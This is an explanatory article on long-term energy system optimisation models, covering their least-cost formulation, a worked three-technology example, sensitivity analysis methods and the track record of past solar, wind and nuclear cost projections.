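# How reliable are long-term energy transition models? Checking optimisation results against other studies

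## What an energy transition model calculates

An energy system optimisation model finds the cheapest way to supply a country or region with energy over several decades. Modellers enter the demand they expect, the available technologies and their costs, and limits such as a cap on carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. A solver, a program for mathematical problems of this form, then calculates what to build, when to build it and how much to run it. A capacity expansion model is a narrower version, mainly for electricity, that covers power plants, storage and power lines.

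Such models have informed energy policy since the 1970s. For example, the United Kingdom's energy ministry used UK TIMES, a cost-optimising model of the whole British energy system, to assess the country's fifth carbon budget, a legally binding five-year cap on greenhouse gas emissions (Fuso Nerini, Keppo and Strachan, *Myopic decision making in energy system decarbonisation pathways*).

An optimisation model calculates which energy system would be cheapest in, say, 2050 if demand, costs and limits turn out as the modellers entered them. The reliability of its results therefore depends on those inputs and on whether real energy systems develop in anything like a least-cost way.

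### Inputs and outputs

UK TIMES runs on TIMES, a general software framework that modelling teams fill with data for their own region. In the TIMES documentation, *Introduction to the TIMES model* divides the inputs into four groups: demand, resources, policy and technologies.

Demand in these models is for services, such as kilometres of car travel or steam for paper mills. Modellers usually derive it from population and economic growth, using an elasticity that sets how strongly demand responds to that growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, an economy that doubles in size needs about 41 per cent more of the service.

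Modellers enter the supply of each resource in steps, with a certain amount available at one cost and more at a higher cost. Each source also has a resource potential, which is the maximum capacity or energy it can provide in a region of the model. Wind potential depends on the land available for turbines, and rooftop solar potential depends on roof area. Policy inputs include emission caps, taxes, subsidies and restrictions such as a limit on new nuclear plants. The technology data give the efficiency, lifetime and cost of everything the model can build, and modellers add the equipment that already exists. A mature TIMES model may include several thousand technologies for each region.

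*Formalizing best practice for energy system optimization modelling*, by DeCarolis, Daly and colleagues, lists a model's outputs as the capacity of each technology, how much it runs, the marginal price of each form of energy, and emissions. The solver also reports the total cost, which it minimises.

### The problem in symbols

The TIMES documentation's *Core TIMES Model* and the PyPSA documentation's *Objective*, which belongs to an open-source framework popular for electricity studies, differ in notation and detail but share a core. For electricity alone, it looks like this:

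$$
\min_{N,K,g}\ \sum_{y}\frac{1}{(1+d)^{\,y-y_0}}\sum_{i}\Big(I_{i,y}N_{i,y}+F_iK_{i,y}+\sum_{t}w_t\,o_{i,y}\,g_{i,y,t}\Big)
$$

subject to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_i g_{i,y,t} &= D_{y,t} && \text{(demand)}\\
0\le g_{i,y,t} &\le A_{i,t}K_{i,y} && \text{(capacity)}\\
K_{i,y} &= R_{i,y}+\sum_{v\le y,\; y-v<L_i}N_{i,v},\quad N_{i,y}\ge 0 && \text{(plants in service)}\\
K_{i,y} &\le P_i && \text{(potential)}\\
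\sum_i\sum_t w_t\,e_i\,g_{i,y,t} &\le E_y && \text{(emissions)}
\end{aligned}
$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $i,\ y,\ t$ | Technology, year, and time step within the year |
| $N_{i,y}$ | Unknown: new capacity of technology $i$ in year $y$, in megawatts (MW) |
| $K_{i,y}$ | Unknown: total capacity in service in year $y$, in MW |
| $g_{i,y,t}$ | Unknown: output during time step $t$, in MW |
| $d,\ y_0$ | Discount rate, and the year to which it converts all costs |
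| $I_{i,y}$ | Cost of building one MW, less any value the plant still has when the modelled period ends |
| $F_i$ | Yearly upkeep of one MW |
| $o_{i,y}$ | Cost of producing one megawatt-hour (MWh), mostly fuel |
| $w_t$ | Hours that time step $t$ stands for; over a year they add up to 8,760 |
| $D_{y,t}$ | Demand, in MW |
| $A_{i,t}$ | Share of capacity available at time $t$, between 0 and 1 |
| $R_{i,y}$ | Capacity from before the modelled period that is still in service |
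| $v,\ L_i$ | Year of construction, and lifetime in years |
| $P_i$ | Resource potential, here in MW |
| $e_i,\ E_y$ | CO2 emissions per MWh, and the yearly limit on their total |

The expression to minimise adds up the costs of building, maintaining and running all technologies over all years. The fraction in front gives later costs less weight, which matters a great deal over several decades. Demand must equal supply in every time step, with charging storage counted as consumption and discharging it as supply. No plant can produce more than its available capacity, which is zero for a solar panel at night.

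Models limit emissions in different ways. *Exploring carbon dioxide removal strategies to help decarbonise Europe using high-resolution modelling* (2026) sets one limit for the whole continent, so one country can emit more if another emits less. *Price Formation in a Highly-Renewable, Sector-Coupled Energy System* (Geis, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) represents the atmosphere as a storage tank whose size is the CO2 budget.

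Modellers often add further limits, for instance on how fast a technology can grow. The TIMES documentation warns that a tight growth limit can "railroad" the model, and DeCarolis and colleagues warn that modellers may add limits until the result matches what they already believed.

All of these expressions are linear, meaning they add up unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers and never multiply one unknown by another. This lets the solver find a true minimum even for very large problems. It also makes the model somewhat less realistic, because the solution can include a tenth of a nuclear reactor unless the modeller forbids it.

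### A small example

The costs of building and running a plant combine into a single cost per MWh. The sample wind turbine in the PyPSA documentation costs 1.2 million euros per MW to build. Repaying this over 25 years at 7 per cent interest, plus 12,000 euros a year for upkeep, comes to about 115,000 euros a year. If the turbine averages 30 per cent of its full output, each MW yields 2,628 MWh a year, so each MWh costs about 44 euros.

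With costs in that form, a whole optimisation fits on one line. Take a region that needs 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, where one TWh is a million MWh. It has three options, none of which emits CO2 in operation:

| Option | Cost (euros per MWh) | Limit (TWh a year) | Cheapest mix (TWh a year) | Annual cost (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 50 | 60 | 60 | 3,000 |
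| Solar with storage | 60 | none | 40 | 2,400 |
| Nuclear | 62 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 100 | 5,400 |

The model minimises $50w+60s+62n$ subject to $w+s+n=100$, $w\le 60$ and $w,s,n\ge 0$. Wind is cheapest, so the model uses the full 60 TWh allowed. Solar with storage is next cheapest and supplies the remaining 40 TWh. The model uses no nuclear, although it costs only 2 euros more than solar.

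The example balances supply and demand over a whole year, so it can miss a shortage on a windless January evening. Real models balance them hour by hour, or at least over a set of representative periods. UK TIMES, which covers transport, heating and industry as well as electricity, divides the year into 16 time slices. By contrast, the model in *Climate2Energy* (2025) covers 32 European countries and 20 years of hourly weather. It has 519 investment variables, 145 million operational variables and 156 million constraints.

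### Why minimise cost?

The mathematics does not explain why an energy system should have the lowest possible cost. In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Trutnevyte (2016) reviews the two arguments modellers usually give for this assumption.

One can interpret the model as describing the choices of a social planner, a single decision-maker who wants the best outcome for society as a whole. If demand responds to prices, the planner maximises total surplus, which is the amount consumers would have been willing to pay for energy minus the cost of supplying it. If demand is fixed, the amount consumers would have been willing to pay is fixed too, so the planner only has to minimise cost. On this interpretation, a result is a recommendation. The obvious objection is that no such planner exists, and that this has been especially true since governments opened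 electricity markets to competition.

The other argument is based on market equilibrium. *Economic rationale of the TIMES modeling approach*, part of the TIMES documentation, sets out the theorem that under perfect competition, firms and consumers who each pursue their own gain arrive at the same quantities as the planner. In the small example, one more MWh of demand would cost 60 euros to serve, because wind has reached its limit and solar is the next cheapest. Economists call this the shadow price of demand, and in a competitive market it is also the market price. At 60 euros, wind owners earn 10 euros per MWh above their costs but cannot expand because they have no sites left. Solar owners break even, and a nuclear plant would lose 2 euros on every MWh. Nobody gains by changing anything, so the market settles on the planner's mix. Geis and colleagues derive electricity prices for Germany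 from their model in this way, but they call the result a proxy because real markets have features that the model lacks.

The theorem needs strong conditions. Every firm must be too small to influence the price, and the standard version also assumes that everyone knows all future prices and policies. If one company owned all the solar in the example, it could charge just under 62 euros before nuclear undercut it, and the price would no longer reflect its costs. Trutnevyte adds that real decision-makers care about more than cost and often settle for an option that is good enough. These objections still leave room for a weaker argument that costs matter a lot, so the real transition will probably end up somewhere near the cheapest one. We can test that claim against the historical record.

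### Other kinds of model

Simulation models describe how firms and households choose, without assuming that they always choose the cheapest option. They use formulas to divide the market among competing technologies, so a more expensive one can still get a share. In the small example, a simulation would probably give nuclear a good part of the market, because other considerations can easily outweigh a difference of 2 euros per MWh.

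An integrated assessment model is usually global and links energy with the economy, land use and climate, but in less technical detail than an optimisation model. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two types overlap, since many integrated assessment models have an optimisation model at their core. TIAM-UCL, for example, is a global version of TIMES that researchers usually run with a climate module and a simple model of the economy, according to the IAMC's *Model Documentation*. Trutnevyte counted 30 integrated assessment models behind the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Half of them minimised costs outright, and the rest gave priority to cheap technologies in their simulations. Doubts about the least-cost rule therefore apply to integrated assessment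 models as well as to national energy plans.

### Scenarios, forecasts and uncertainty

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario is one run or storyline under stated assumptions, with no probability attached. The International Energy Agency (IEA) builds its yearly *World Energy Outlook* on scenarios. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, from the 2025 edition, presents several, "none of which is a forecast". In one, governments keep to the laws and measures already in place, and world energy demand rises by 15 per cent by 2035. In another, they also carry out policies they have proposed but not yet adopted, and demand rises by 8 per cent. A third starts from the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 and works out a route to it, and demand falls.

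The same text described oil markets as well supplied in the near term. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the next edition, a year later, stressed the "profound uncertainty" created by the Hormuz crisis. The 2025 scenarios remain valid descriptions of what follows from their assumptions. However, how well those assumptions fit the world has changed, and a scenario does not measure that fit.

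DeCarolis and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's results may be wrong. The first is parametric uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the input values. In the small example, nuclear power might cost 58 euros instead of 62. The second is structural uncertainty, which concerns the equations and cannot be removed with better data. The most basic models leave out the different aims of investors and households. They also take the cost of each technology as given, even where building more of it would make it cheaper, and ignore the effect of energy prices on the wider economy. Modellers can add each of these features, but they may choose the wrong equations to represent it.

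### Three different checks

People who ask whether a model is right may mean any of three checks, and a model that passes one may fail another.

The narrowest test is whether the code solves the stated problem. Anyone can check the small example by hand. For larger models, DeCarolis and colleagues recommend running a simple case through a spreadsheet or a second model. They cite a team that ran the same data through two models, Temoa and MARKAL, and found that MARKAL built too little end-use equipment when demand varied during the year. Shadow prices also help, because an absurd price often indicates a typing error in the data. If a model passes, its arithmetic is correct, but its cost figures may still be wrong.

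Another check is to compare the result with independent studies. If a second team also finds 60 per cent wind, the first result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. This agreement is weaker evidence the less independent the teams were. They may have used the same cost figures, and DeCarolis and colleagues note that modellers adjust their models partly in response to other models' projections and dislike straying far from their peers.

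The hardest check is whether a model's results match actual events. Researchers can check this for past years with a hindcast, in which they run the model over a period that has already ended. Trutnevyte did this for British electricity from 1990 to 2014.

Nobody can do this for 2050 yet, and waiting will only partly help. Suppose the small example describes 2050, and that year the region actually gets 50 TWh from wind, 30 from solar and 20 from nuclear. Nuclear may have become cheaper than the modellers assumed, or local opposition may have closed some of the wind sites. Either would mean the inputs were wrong. But the government may also have paid extra to keep a nuclear industry, which would be evidence against the least-cost rule itself. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to rerun the model with the actual costs and limits in 2050, and the cost of the systems that nobody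 built would still be an estimate. The model may also have influenced the outcome, since governments use such results to set policy.

DeCarolis and colleagues conclude that the delay also makes it hard to link improvements in a model to more accurate projections. A weather forecaster learns within days whether a new equation helped, while an energy modeller would have to wait a quarter of a century.

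## How demand, cost and potential assumptions determine the result

Some input changes can affect a result much more than others, as the small example shows. In that example, wind cost 50 euros per MWh, solar with storage 60 and nuclear 62. The first row of the table shows the starting case, and each later row shows the result of changing one assumption and solving the problem again.

| Change | Wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | Nuclear (TWh) | Annual cost (million euros) | Change in cost |
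|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 | 5,400 | |
| Solar costs 63 euros instead of 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 5,480 | +1.5% |
| Demand is 120 TWh instead of 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 6,600 | +22% |
| Wind potential is 30 TWh instead of 60 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 5,700 | +5.6% |

If solar costs 5 per cent more, it drops out of the mix, but total cost rises by only 1.5 per cent because nuclear was already almost as cheap. Higher demand raises total cost much more and adds no new technology. Cost grows slightly faster than demand because wind has already reached its full potential, so solar supplies the whole increase and grows by half. If the wind potential is halved, solar replaces the missing 30 TWh at an extra 10 euros per MWh.

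### Why the cheapest mix jumps

Once wind has reached its limit, 40 TWh of demand remain for solar and nuclear. Every MWh moved from nuclear to solar saves 2 euros, so the cheapest solution is to meet all the remaining demand with solar. If solar costs 63 euros per MWh, every MWh moved from solar to nuclear saves 1 euro, and the cheapest solution is all nuclear. At exactly 62 euros, every split costs the same, and the solver returns one of them.

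Larger linear problems behave the same way. Their constraints enclose a many-sided shape containing every feasible system, and at least one corner of that shape is always a cheapest solution. A small change in costs usually leaves the same corner cheapest, but a slightly larger one can shift the solution to a distant corner with very different plants. Total cost does not jump, because the two corners cost the same when the solution switches. Trutnevyte credits Keepin and Wynne with pointing out that small differences in input costs cause large differences in solutions, a weakness of energy models.

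Models of real countries contain many regions and time steps, so their results shift from one technology to another in many small steps instead of one large one. The first solar panels go to the best sites and replace expensive electricity. Later ones go to worse sites and produce at hours when other panels already meet much of the demand, so solar loses its advantage gradually.

Cost thresholds still affect the results. Müller, Schöb and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems*, ran a model 10,000 times each for Germany and Great Britain with randomly drawn inputs. Most technologies stayed at zero until their investment cost fell below a threshold, then grew roughly linearly as it fell further. For small modular reactors in Britain in 2030, the threshold was about 5,010 euros per kilowatt (kW), but it varied widely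 with the cost of competing technologies. Some runs included the reactors at 6,600 euros, and others left them out at 2,600. For British nuclear power as a whole, the runs fell mostly into two groups, one with up to about 400 TWh a year and the other with little or none.

*A framework for global sensitivity analysis in long-term energy systems planning* (Nicoli, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split for electric cars in a model of the Italian energy system. In one set of runs, transport in 2050 used either about 11 TWh of electricity, all for railways, or around 83 TWh when electric cars became competitive.

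### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A constraint is binding if the solution reaches it and loosening it would lower the total cost. The wind limit in the starting case is binding. Raising it by one MWh would replace a MWh of solar at 60 euros with wind at 50, so its shadow price is 10 euros per MWh. The shadow price of demand, as before, is 60 euros per MWh.

The solver produces these figures along with the solution, and they are enough to calculate two rows of the table without solving again. Losing 30 TWh of wind costs 30 million MWh times 10 euros per MWh, or 300 million euros. Another 20 TWh of demand costs 20 million MWh times 60 euros per MWh, or 1,200 million euros.

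This shortcut works only while the same constraints bind and the same technology supplies the last MWh. If solar costs 63 euros, nuclear supplies the last MWh, and the shadow prices become 12 euros for the wind limit and 62 euros for demand. If the wind potential rose above 100 TWh, wind would meet all demand and additional wind sites would not reduce the total cost.

In the German model of Müller and colleagues, the available sea floor limits offshore wind to about 200 TWh a year. Offshore wind soon reaches that limit as it gets cheaper, and further cost reductions add no output. An emission limit also has a shadow price, which modellers interpret as a carbon price. *Identifying demand-side measures that matter most for Europe's decarbonisation* (Rahdan, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) models a net-zero European energy system that costs 936 billion euros a year and needs a carbon price of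 490 euros per tonne of CO2.

They then reduced demand in one sector at a time. Total cost fell linearly with each uniform cut, but the average electricity price hardly changed. In the small example, a cut from 100 to 90 TWh also lowers the cost by 11 per cent and leaves the price at 60 euros. Uniform cuts reduce the amount of equipment needed, but the price is set by meeting demand in the hardest hours, which remains just as difficult.

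The timing of demand matters as well as its total. When Rahdan and colleagues cut peak heating demand by 40 per cent, annual heating demand fell by only 5 per cent, yet the cost saving was almost twice that of a uniform 5 per cent cut. They treated both measures as free, so the savings exclude any cost of changing people's behaviour.

### Changing one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis measures how a model's outputs respond to its inputs. The simplest method, used in the opening table, is to change one input, solve the model again, and restore the input's original value before changing the next. Testing a low and a high value for each of 14 inputs takes 29 runs, including the central one. According to Nicoli and colleagues, most sensitivity studies of energy system optimisation models have used this method.

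Its weakness is that it misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose that solar and nuclear might each cost 10 euros more than in the starting case:

| Solar cost (euros per MWh) | Nuclear cost (euros per MWh) | Annual cost (million euros) | Solar output (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | 5,400 | 40 |
| 60 | 72 | 5,400 | 40 |
| 70 | 62 | 5,480 | 0 |
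| 70 | 72 | 5,800 | 40 |

Raising only the nuclear cost changes nothing, and raising only the solar cost adds 80 million euros, but raising both adds 400 million. When only solar is expensive, cheap nuclear limits the increase. Testing one input at a time never covers the case where both are expensive, so it makes the nuclear cost look irrelevant and puts the combined increase at only about 80 million.

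The number of combinations grows too fast for modellers to solve the problem by running them all. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) considers inputs that can each be low, central or high, which gives $3^N$ scenarios for $N$ inputs. Ten inputs give 59,049 scenarios, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A coarse model of European electricity in *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (Neumann and Brown, 2021) takes about five minutes per run. At that speed, running the scenarios one after another would take nearly seven months for ten inputs and about 33,000 years for twenty.

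Elder and colleagues add that the central scenario represents the whole set less well as the number of inputs grows. With 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will fall more than two standard deviations from its central value.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling tests random combinations of input values. The modeller gives each input a range and a probability distribution, draws a value for each, runs the model, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The results show how widely each output varies.

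The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the number of inputs. Nicoli and colleagues used 1,000 runs for each version of their model and expected a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 3 per cent. Halving such an error takes four times as many runs. Trutnevyte used 500 draws for the British hindcast. Müller and colleagues argue that fewer than 500 may be too few for a large model with many uncertain inputs.

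Analysts cannot tell from the spread alone which input caused it, but they can look for correlations between inputs and outputs in the same runs, as Müller and colleagues did. The correlation between a technology's investment cost and its output was typically between −0.30 and −0.73. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so even a correlation of −0.73 leaves almost half of the variation to other inputs, interactions and thresholds.

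### Morris screening

The Morris method needs far fewer runs and is useful when a model has many inputs or takes long to solve. The analyst first solves the model at a random combination of inputs, then changes one input by a fixed step, solves again and records the change in the output. The analyst then does the same for each remaining input, keeping the earlier changes. After $k+1$ runs, each of the $k$ inputs has changed once, which completes one trajectory. The analyst repeats this from $r$ different starting points.

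The change in output $Y$ per unit step $\Delta$ is the elementary effect of input $i$. Its average size over all trajectories is the main measure of importance:

$$
EE_i=\frac{Y(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k)-Y(x_1,\dots,x_k)}{\Delta},\qquad
\mu_i^*=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left|EE_i^{(j)}\right|
$$

The bars denote absolute values, which prevent positive and negative effects from cancelling out. Analysts also calculate the standard deviation of the effects. In the example above, a 10-euro rise in the nuclear cost adds nothing if solar costs 60 euros and 320 million if solar costs 70. Measuring the effect from several starting points can reveal this difference. The large standard deviation then indicates an interaction or a curved response, but it does not show which inputs interact.

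*The relative importance of uncertain parameters and structural formulation* (Moksnes and Usher, 2025) applied the method to electricity models of Kenya and Benin. With 14 inputs and 10 trajectories, this required 150 runs per country, which took about 66 hours in all. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (Barnes, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2026) began with about 350 uncertain inputs for each of 48 US states. It grouped related inputs, such as the costs of gas furnaces in homes and in commercial buildings, varied each group together, and included only the most influential groups in a Monte Carlo analysis.

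### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of an output among the inputs that cause it. The first-order index of input $X_i$ is

$$
S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}
$$

The inner part, $E[Y\mid X_i]$, is the average output at a given value of $X_i$ while all other inputs vary. The index measures how much this average moves as $X_i$ changes, as a share of the total variance.

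If the four cases above are equally likely, annual cost averages 5,520 million euros, with a variance of 27,200. The average is 5,400 when solar is cheap and 5,640 when it is expensive. Both averages are 120 from the overall mean, so their variance is $120^2=14{,}400$, and the first-order index of the solar cost is $14{,}400/27{,}200$, or 53 per cent. For the nuclear cost, the averages are 5,440 and 5,600, which gives an index of 23.5 per cent. The remaining 23.5 per cent comes from the interaction between the two costs.

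A total index adds to an input's own share all the interactions it takes part in:

$$
S_{T_i}=\frac{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}
$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all inputs except $X_i$. The total indices are 76.5 per cent for the solar cost and 47 per cent for the nuclear cost. They add up to more than 100 per cent because both include the interaction.

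According to Moksnes and Usher, this level of detail requires $N(k+2)$ runs, where $k$ is the number of inputs and $N$ is between 500 and 1,000. Their 14 inputs would therefore have needed at least 8,000 runs per country. At the speed of their Morris runs, completing both countries would have taken about five months.

Analysts can reduce computing time with a surrogate model, a statistical approximation that they fit to a limited number of runs of the original model and can then evaluate almost instantly. To find the least-cost systems, Neumann and Brown ran their coarse model with 500 combinations of costs and a more detailed one, which took five hours per run, with 15. Their surrogate reproduced most outputs of the coarse model with an average error below 4 per cent, but it was less accurate for offshore wind and batteries.

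Surrogate models can also fail. Nicoli and colleagues fitted one that accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance when their model of Italy had no climate target. With a net-zero target, it accounted for 20 per cent in one version and 3 per cent in another.

### Inputs that move together

The calculation above assumed that solar and nuclear costs vary independently, but both technologies are expensive to build and cheap to run, so a higher interest rate raises the cost of both. The sample wind turbine described earlier shows the size of this effect. It produces electricity at 34 euros per MWh with 4 per cent interest, 44 euros with 7 per cent and 55 euros with 10 per cent.

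If solar and nuclear always rise together, only two of the four cases can occur, with annual costs of 5,400 and 5,800 million euros. The variance of the cost increases from 27,200 to 40,000, while solar supplies 40 TWh in both cases. Assuming independence would therefore understate the uncertainty about cost and suggest uncertainty about the mix where there is none. When the two inputs rise together, each also has a first-order index of 100 per cent, so the indices cannot be used to separate their effects.

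Monte Carlo sampling can handle such links if the modeller knows how strong they are, but modellers seldom do. Nicoli and colleagues sampled the prices of pipeline gas and liquefied natural gas together but treated most other inputs as independent. Neumann and Brown assumed independence throughout, although they note that onshore and offshore turbines may develop together.

### Which inputs matter most for cost

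Four of these studies rank inputs for national or continental models. The cost column shows total system cost for every study except the US one, for which it shows the average marginal cost of energy.

| Study | Inputs varied | Method and runs | Leading inputs for cost | Leading inputs for other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicoli and colleagues: Italy, all sectors, to 2050 | Demand, costs, efficiencies, capacity factors, potentials; standard deviations of 10 to 30% | Monte Carlo, 1,000 per version | Without a climate target, car travel; with net zero, solar capacity factor or solar potential | Transport without a climate target: car travel, then cost of electric cars |
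| Barnes and colleagues: 48 US states, all sectors, 2030 | About 350; published ranges, or a standard margin such as ±5% where there were none | Morris, then Monte Carlo | Natural gas and petrol prices in most states | CO2: often efficiency of petrol cars and limits on electric car uptake |
| Moksnes and Usher: Kenya and Benin, electricity, to 2040 | 14, including a discount rate of 8 to 21% in Kenya and 7 to 20% in Benin | Morris, 150 per country | Demand, then discount rate | Renewable share: demand and discount rate, with larger roles for fuel and equipment costs |
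| Neumann and Brown: Europe, fully renewable electricity | Yearly costs of five technologies, from ±16% for offshore wind to ±61% for batteries | Sobol indices from a surrogate; 500 coarse and 15 detailed runs | Onshore wind, then hydrogen storage | Grid expansion: cost of hydrogen storage |

The more of an item the system uses, the more its price affects total cost. In the small example, an increase of one euro per MWh adds 60 million euros a year for wind, 40 million for solar and nothing for nuclear. This helps explain why onshore wind has the largest effect on total cost in Neumann and Brown, even though its own cost varies much less than that of batteries. The cheapest systems contain a lot of onshore wind. Across all the cost combinations in that study, total cost ranged from 160 to 220 billion euros a year.

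Demand strongly affects the result because it determines how much the system has to build. In modelling for Italy, transport made up about two-thirds of total system costs over 2030 to 2050, and the distance people drive was about eight times as important as the other inputs when there was no climate target.

The net-zero target changed this ranking. The Italian model then used all its available renewable potential, so slightly higher limits on solar, wind and biomass would have cut costs considerably. Interactions between inputs also became stronger. Nicoli and colleagues fixed the leading input and repeated the analysis with the same 10 per cent spread for all inputs. Without a climate target, the importance scores of 97 per cent of the other inputs changed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the target, 73 per cent changed by more than that. Tests that vary one input at a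 time are therefore least reliable for the deep decarbonisation scenarios that most interest governments.

### Which inputs matter most for the technology mix

If every cost in the small example rose by 10 per cent, the total would rise by 10 per cent but the mix would stay the same, because it depends on relative costs. For Germany in 2035, Müller and colleagues found that solar tended to supply more than a quarter of electricity when its investment cost was below 27 per cent of that of wind. In Britain, which has less sun and more wind, solar's investment cost had to be below 20 per cent of that of onshore wind.

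An input can therefore have little effect on cost but a large effect on the mix. In the four-case example, the first-order index of the nuclear cost is 23.5 per cent for total cost but 33 per cent for solar output, where the solar cost has the same index. In a real example from Italy, the cost of electric cars hardly affected the cost of transport, because electric cars were too expensive to appear in most runs. In the few runs where they did appear, they changed fuel use and emissions a great deal.

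The results for Benin show the same pattern. On the scaled Morris measure, the natural gas price scored 0.03 for total cost and 0.20 for the share of renewable electricity, while the cost of solar panels scored 0.01 and 0.17. Reporting sensitivities only for total cost would make both inputs seem unimportant.

An assumption about one part of the system can also change the result for another. In Neumann and Brown, the amount of new transmission depends strongly on the cost of hydrogen storage, because both balance the variability of wind. Storage holds energy for several weeks, and long power lines bring it from places where the wind is still blowing.

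Together, the inputs can change the mix greatly. In Müller and colleagues' model runs for Germany, solar output in 2045 ranged from about 200 to 750 TWh. Wind output differed by roughly 350 TWh between the 5th and 95th percentiles, but even the 5th percentile was above 400 TWh. The model therefore supports the conclusion that Germany needs a lot of wind much more strongly than it supports any exact amount.

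### Why a ranking depends on the ranges

Each ranking also depends on how far the analyst let the inputs vary. In the small example, suppose demand can lie anywhere between 90 and 110 TWh and the cost of wind between 45 and 55 euros, with all values equally likely. Demand then changes the annual cost by up to 600 million euros either way, and wind by up to 300 million. Variance grows with the square of these amounts, so demand accounts for 80 per cent of the variance and wind for 20 per cent. If the analyst instead thinks wind could cost between 40 and 60 euros, the shares become 50 per cent each, even though the energy system is the same.

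When Nicoli and colleagues gave every input a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the solar capacity factor, which is average output as a share of full output, was the most influential input in the net-zero case. They then gave many inputs larger spreads, including 20 per cent for resource potentials, but left the capacity factor at 10 per cent. Solar potential then became the most influential. Without a climate target, car travel ranked first under both sets of spreads, so that finding is more robust.

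A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs it varies. Neumann and Brown varied only technology costs, so their results cannot show whether demand matters more than the cost of wind. A model's borders also affect which inputs can be ranked. Barnes and colleagues modelled each US state separately, which made the prices of gas and electricity from neighbouring states inputs. Ohio's CO2 emissions were most sensitive to electricity import prices and trade limits. A single model of the whole country would calculate trade between states, so these would no longer be inputs.

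Barnes and colleagues also explain why their ranking differs from those of long-term studies, in which demand, discount rates and technology costs tend to rank highest alongside fuel costs. They gave the cost of a wind turbine in 2030 a narrow range because it is fairly predictable, whereas fuel prices can still change a lot within five years. For state rules that require a minimum share of renewable electricity, they allowed anything from no requirement to the full 2030 target, because US policy had been changing so quickly. Those rules became the most important input for energy costs in California, Maine, Massachusetts and New York, which Barnes and colleagues acknowledge is partly because the range was so wide.

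## How far the input figures can be trusted

The ranges in a sensitivity analysis usually come from published projections, so the analysis can be no more reliable than those projections. Researchers can check old projections of technology costs against what buyers later paid. Resource potentials and demand are harder to check, because both depend on decisions that people have not made yet, such as how close to a village wind turbines may be built.

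### Past cost projections and actual costs

Modellers expected the cost of solar power to fall much more slowly than it did. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compares actual costs with 2,905 projections from nine teams of integrated assessment modellers. On average, the teams projected that the cost of a solar installation would fall by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6 per cent a year. It actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over the decade, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23 per cent, compared with an actual fall of about 80 per cent.

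Researchers at US national laboratories made the same mistake. In NREL's *A Decade of Transformation*, a video by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), the scientist Ryan Wiser recalls expecting large solar projects to cost about 2,500 dollars per kW in 2050. In 2022 they cost about 1,000. NREL also publishes cost projections every year, and Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, in *Are we too pessimistic?*, compared the editions. These are the projected investment costs for 2050, in 2024 dollars per kW:

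| Technology | 2015 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Large solar farms | 1,500 | 700 |
| Onshore wind | 2,200 | 1,200 |
| Offshore wind | 5,900 | 3,300 |

Wind experts had to revise their forecasts just as sharply. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts in 2020 expected wind costs in 2050 to be half what a 2015 survey had predicted. The earlier error is partly understandable, since Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* calls the fall in costs over those five years a historical anomaly, two to four times as fast as the long-term trend would imply for the capacity added.

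More recent projections start closer to actual costs. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues reviewed 40 studies from 2020 onwards and found that nearly all the investment costs for onshore wind were within the range developers were paying. The costs of solar and batteries were still falling faster than most of the studies assumed. Large solar farms averaged about 500 dollars per kW at the end of 2023, while average projections for 2050 ranged from 160 to 630 dollars. Stationary batteries cost around 100 dollars per kWh of storage, less than most projections for 2030. Rooftop solar was an exception. Its average cost per MWh was above the highest projection, although that average combines very different countries.

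Nuclear power, by contrast, has become more expensive worldwide as companies built more reactors, which *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) calls negative learning, though South Korea managed to bring its costs down. EDF, for example, originally expected the French reactor Flamanville 3 to cost 3.3 billion euros. By 2022 its estimate was 13.2 billion before interest, more than three times the original figure after inflation. If a model assumes too high a cost for solar and too low a cost for nuclear, both errors push its mix towards nuclear. In the small example, a gap of 2 euros per MWh was enough to decide between the two technologies.

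Much of the error for solar comes from old data. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues traced the solar costs in one European study through a second study to a third, and they suspect that the figures date from 2015. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, compared their own forecast with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models. In 85 per cent of the scenarios, solar cost more than the median of the forecast. Many scenarios started with a solar cost that was already too high, and correcting for this brought most scenarios close to the median. If Baumgärtner and Farmer are right, modellers could remove much of the bias by updating their data.

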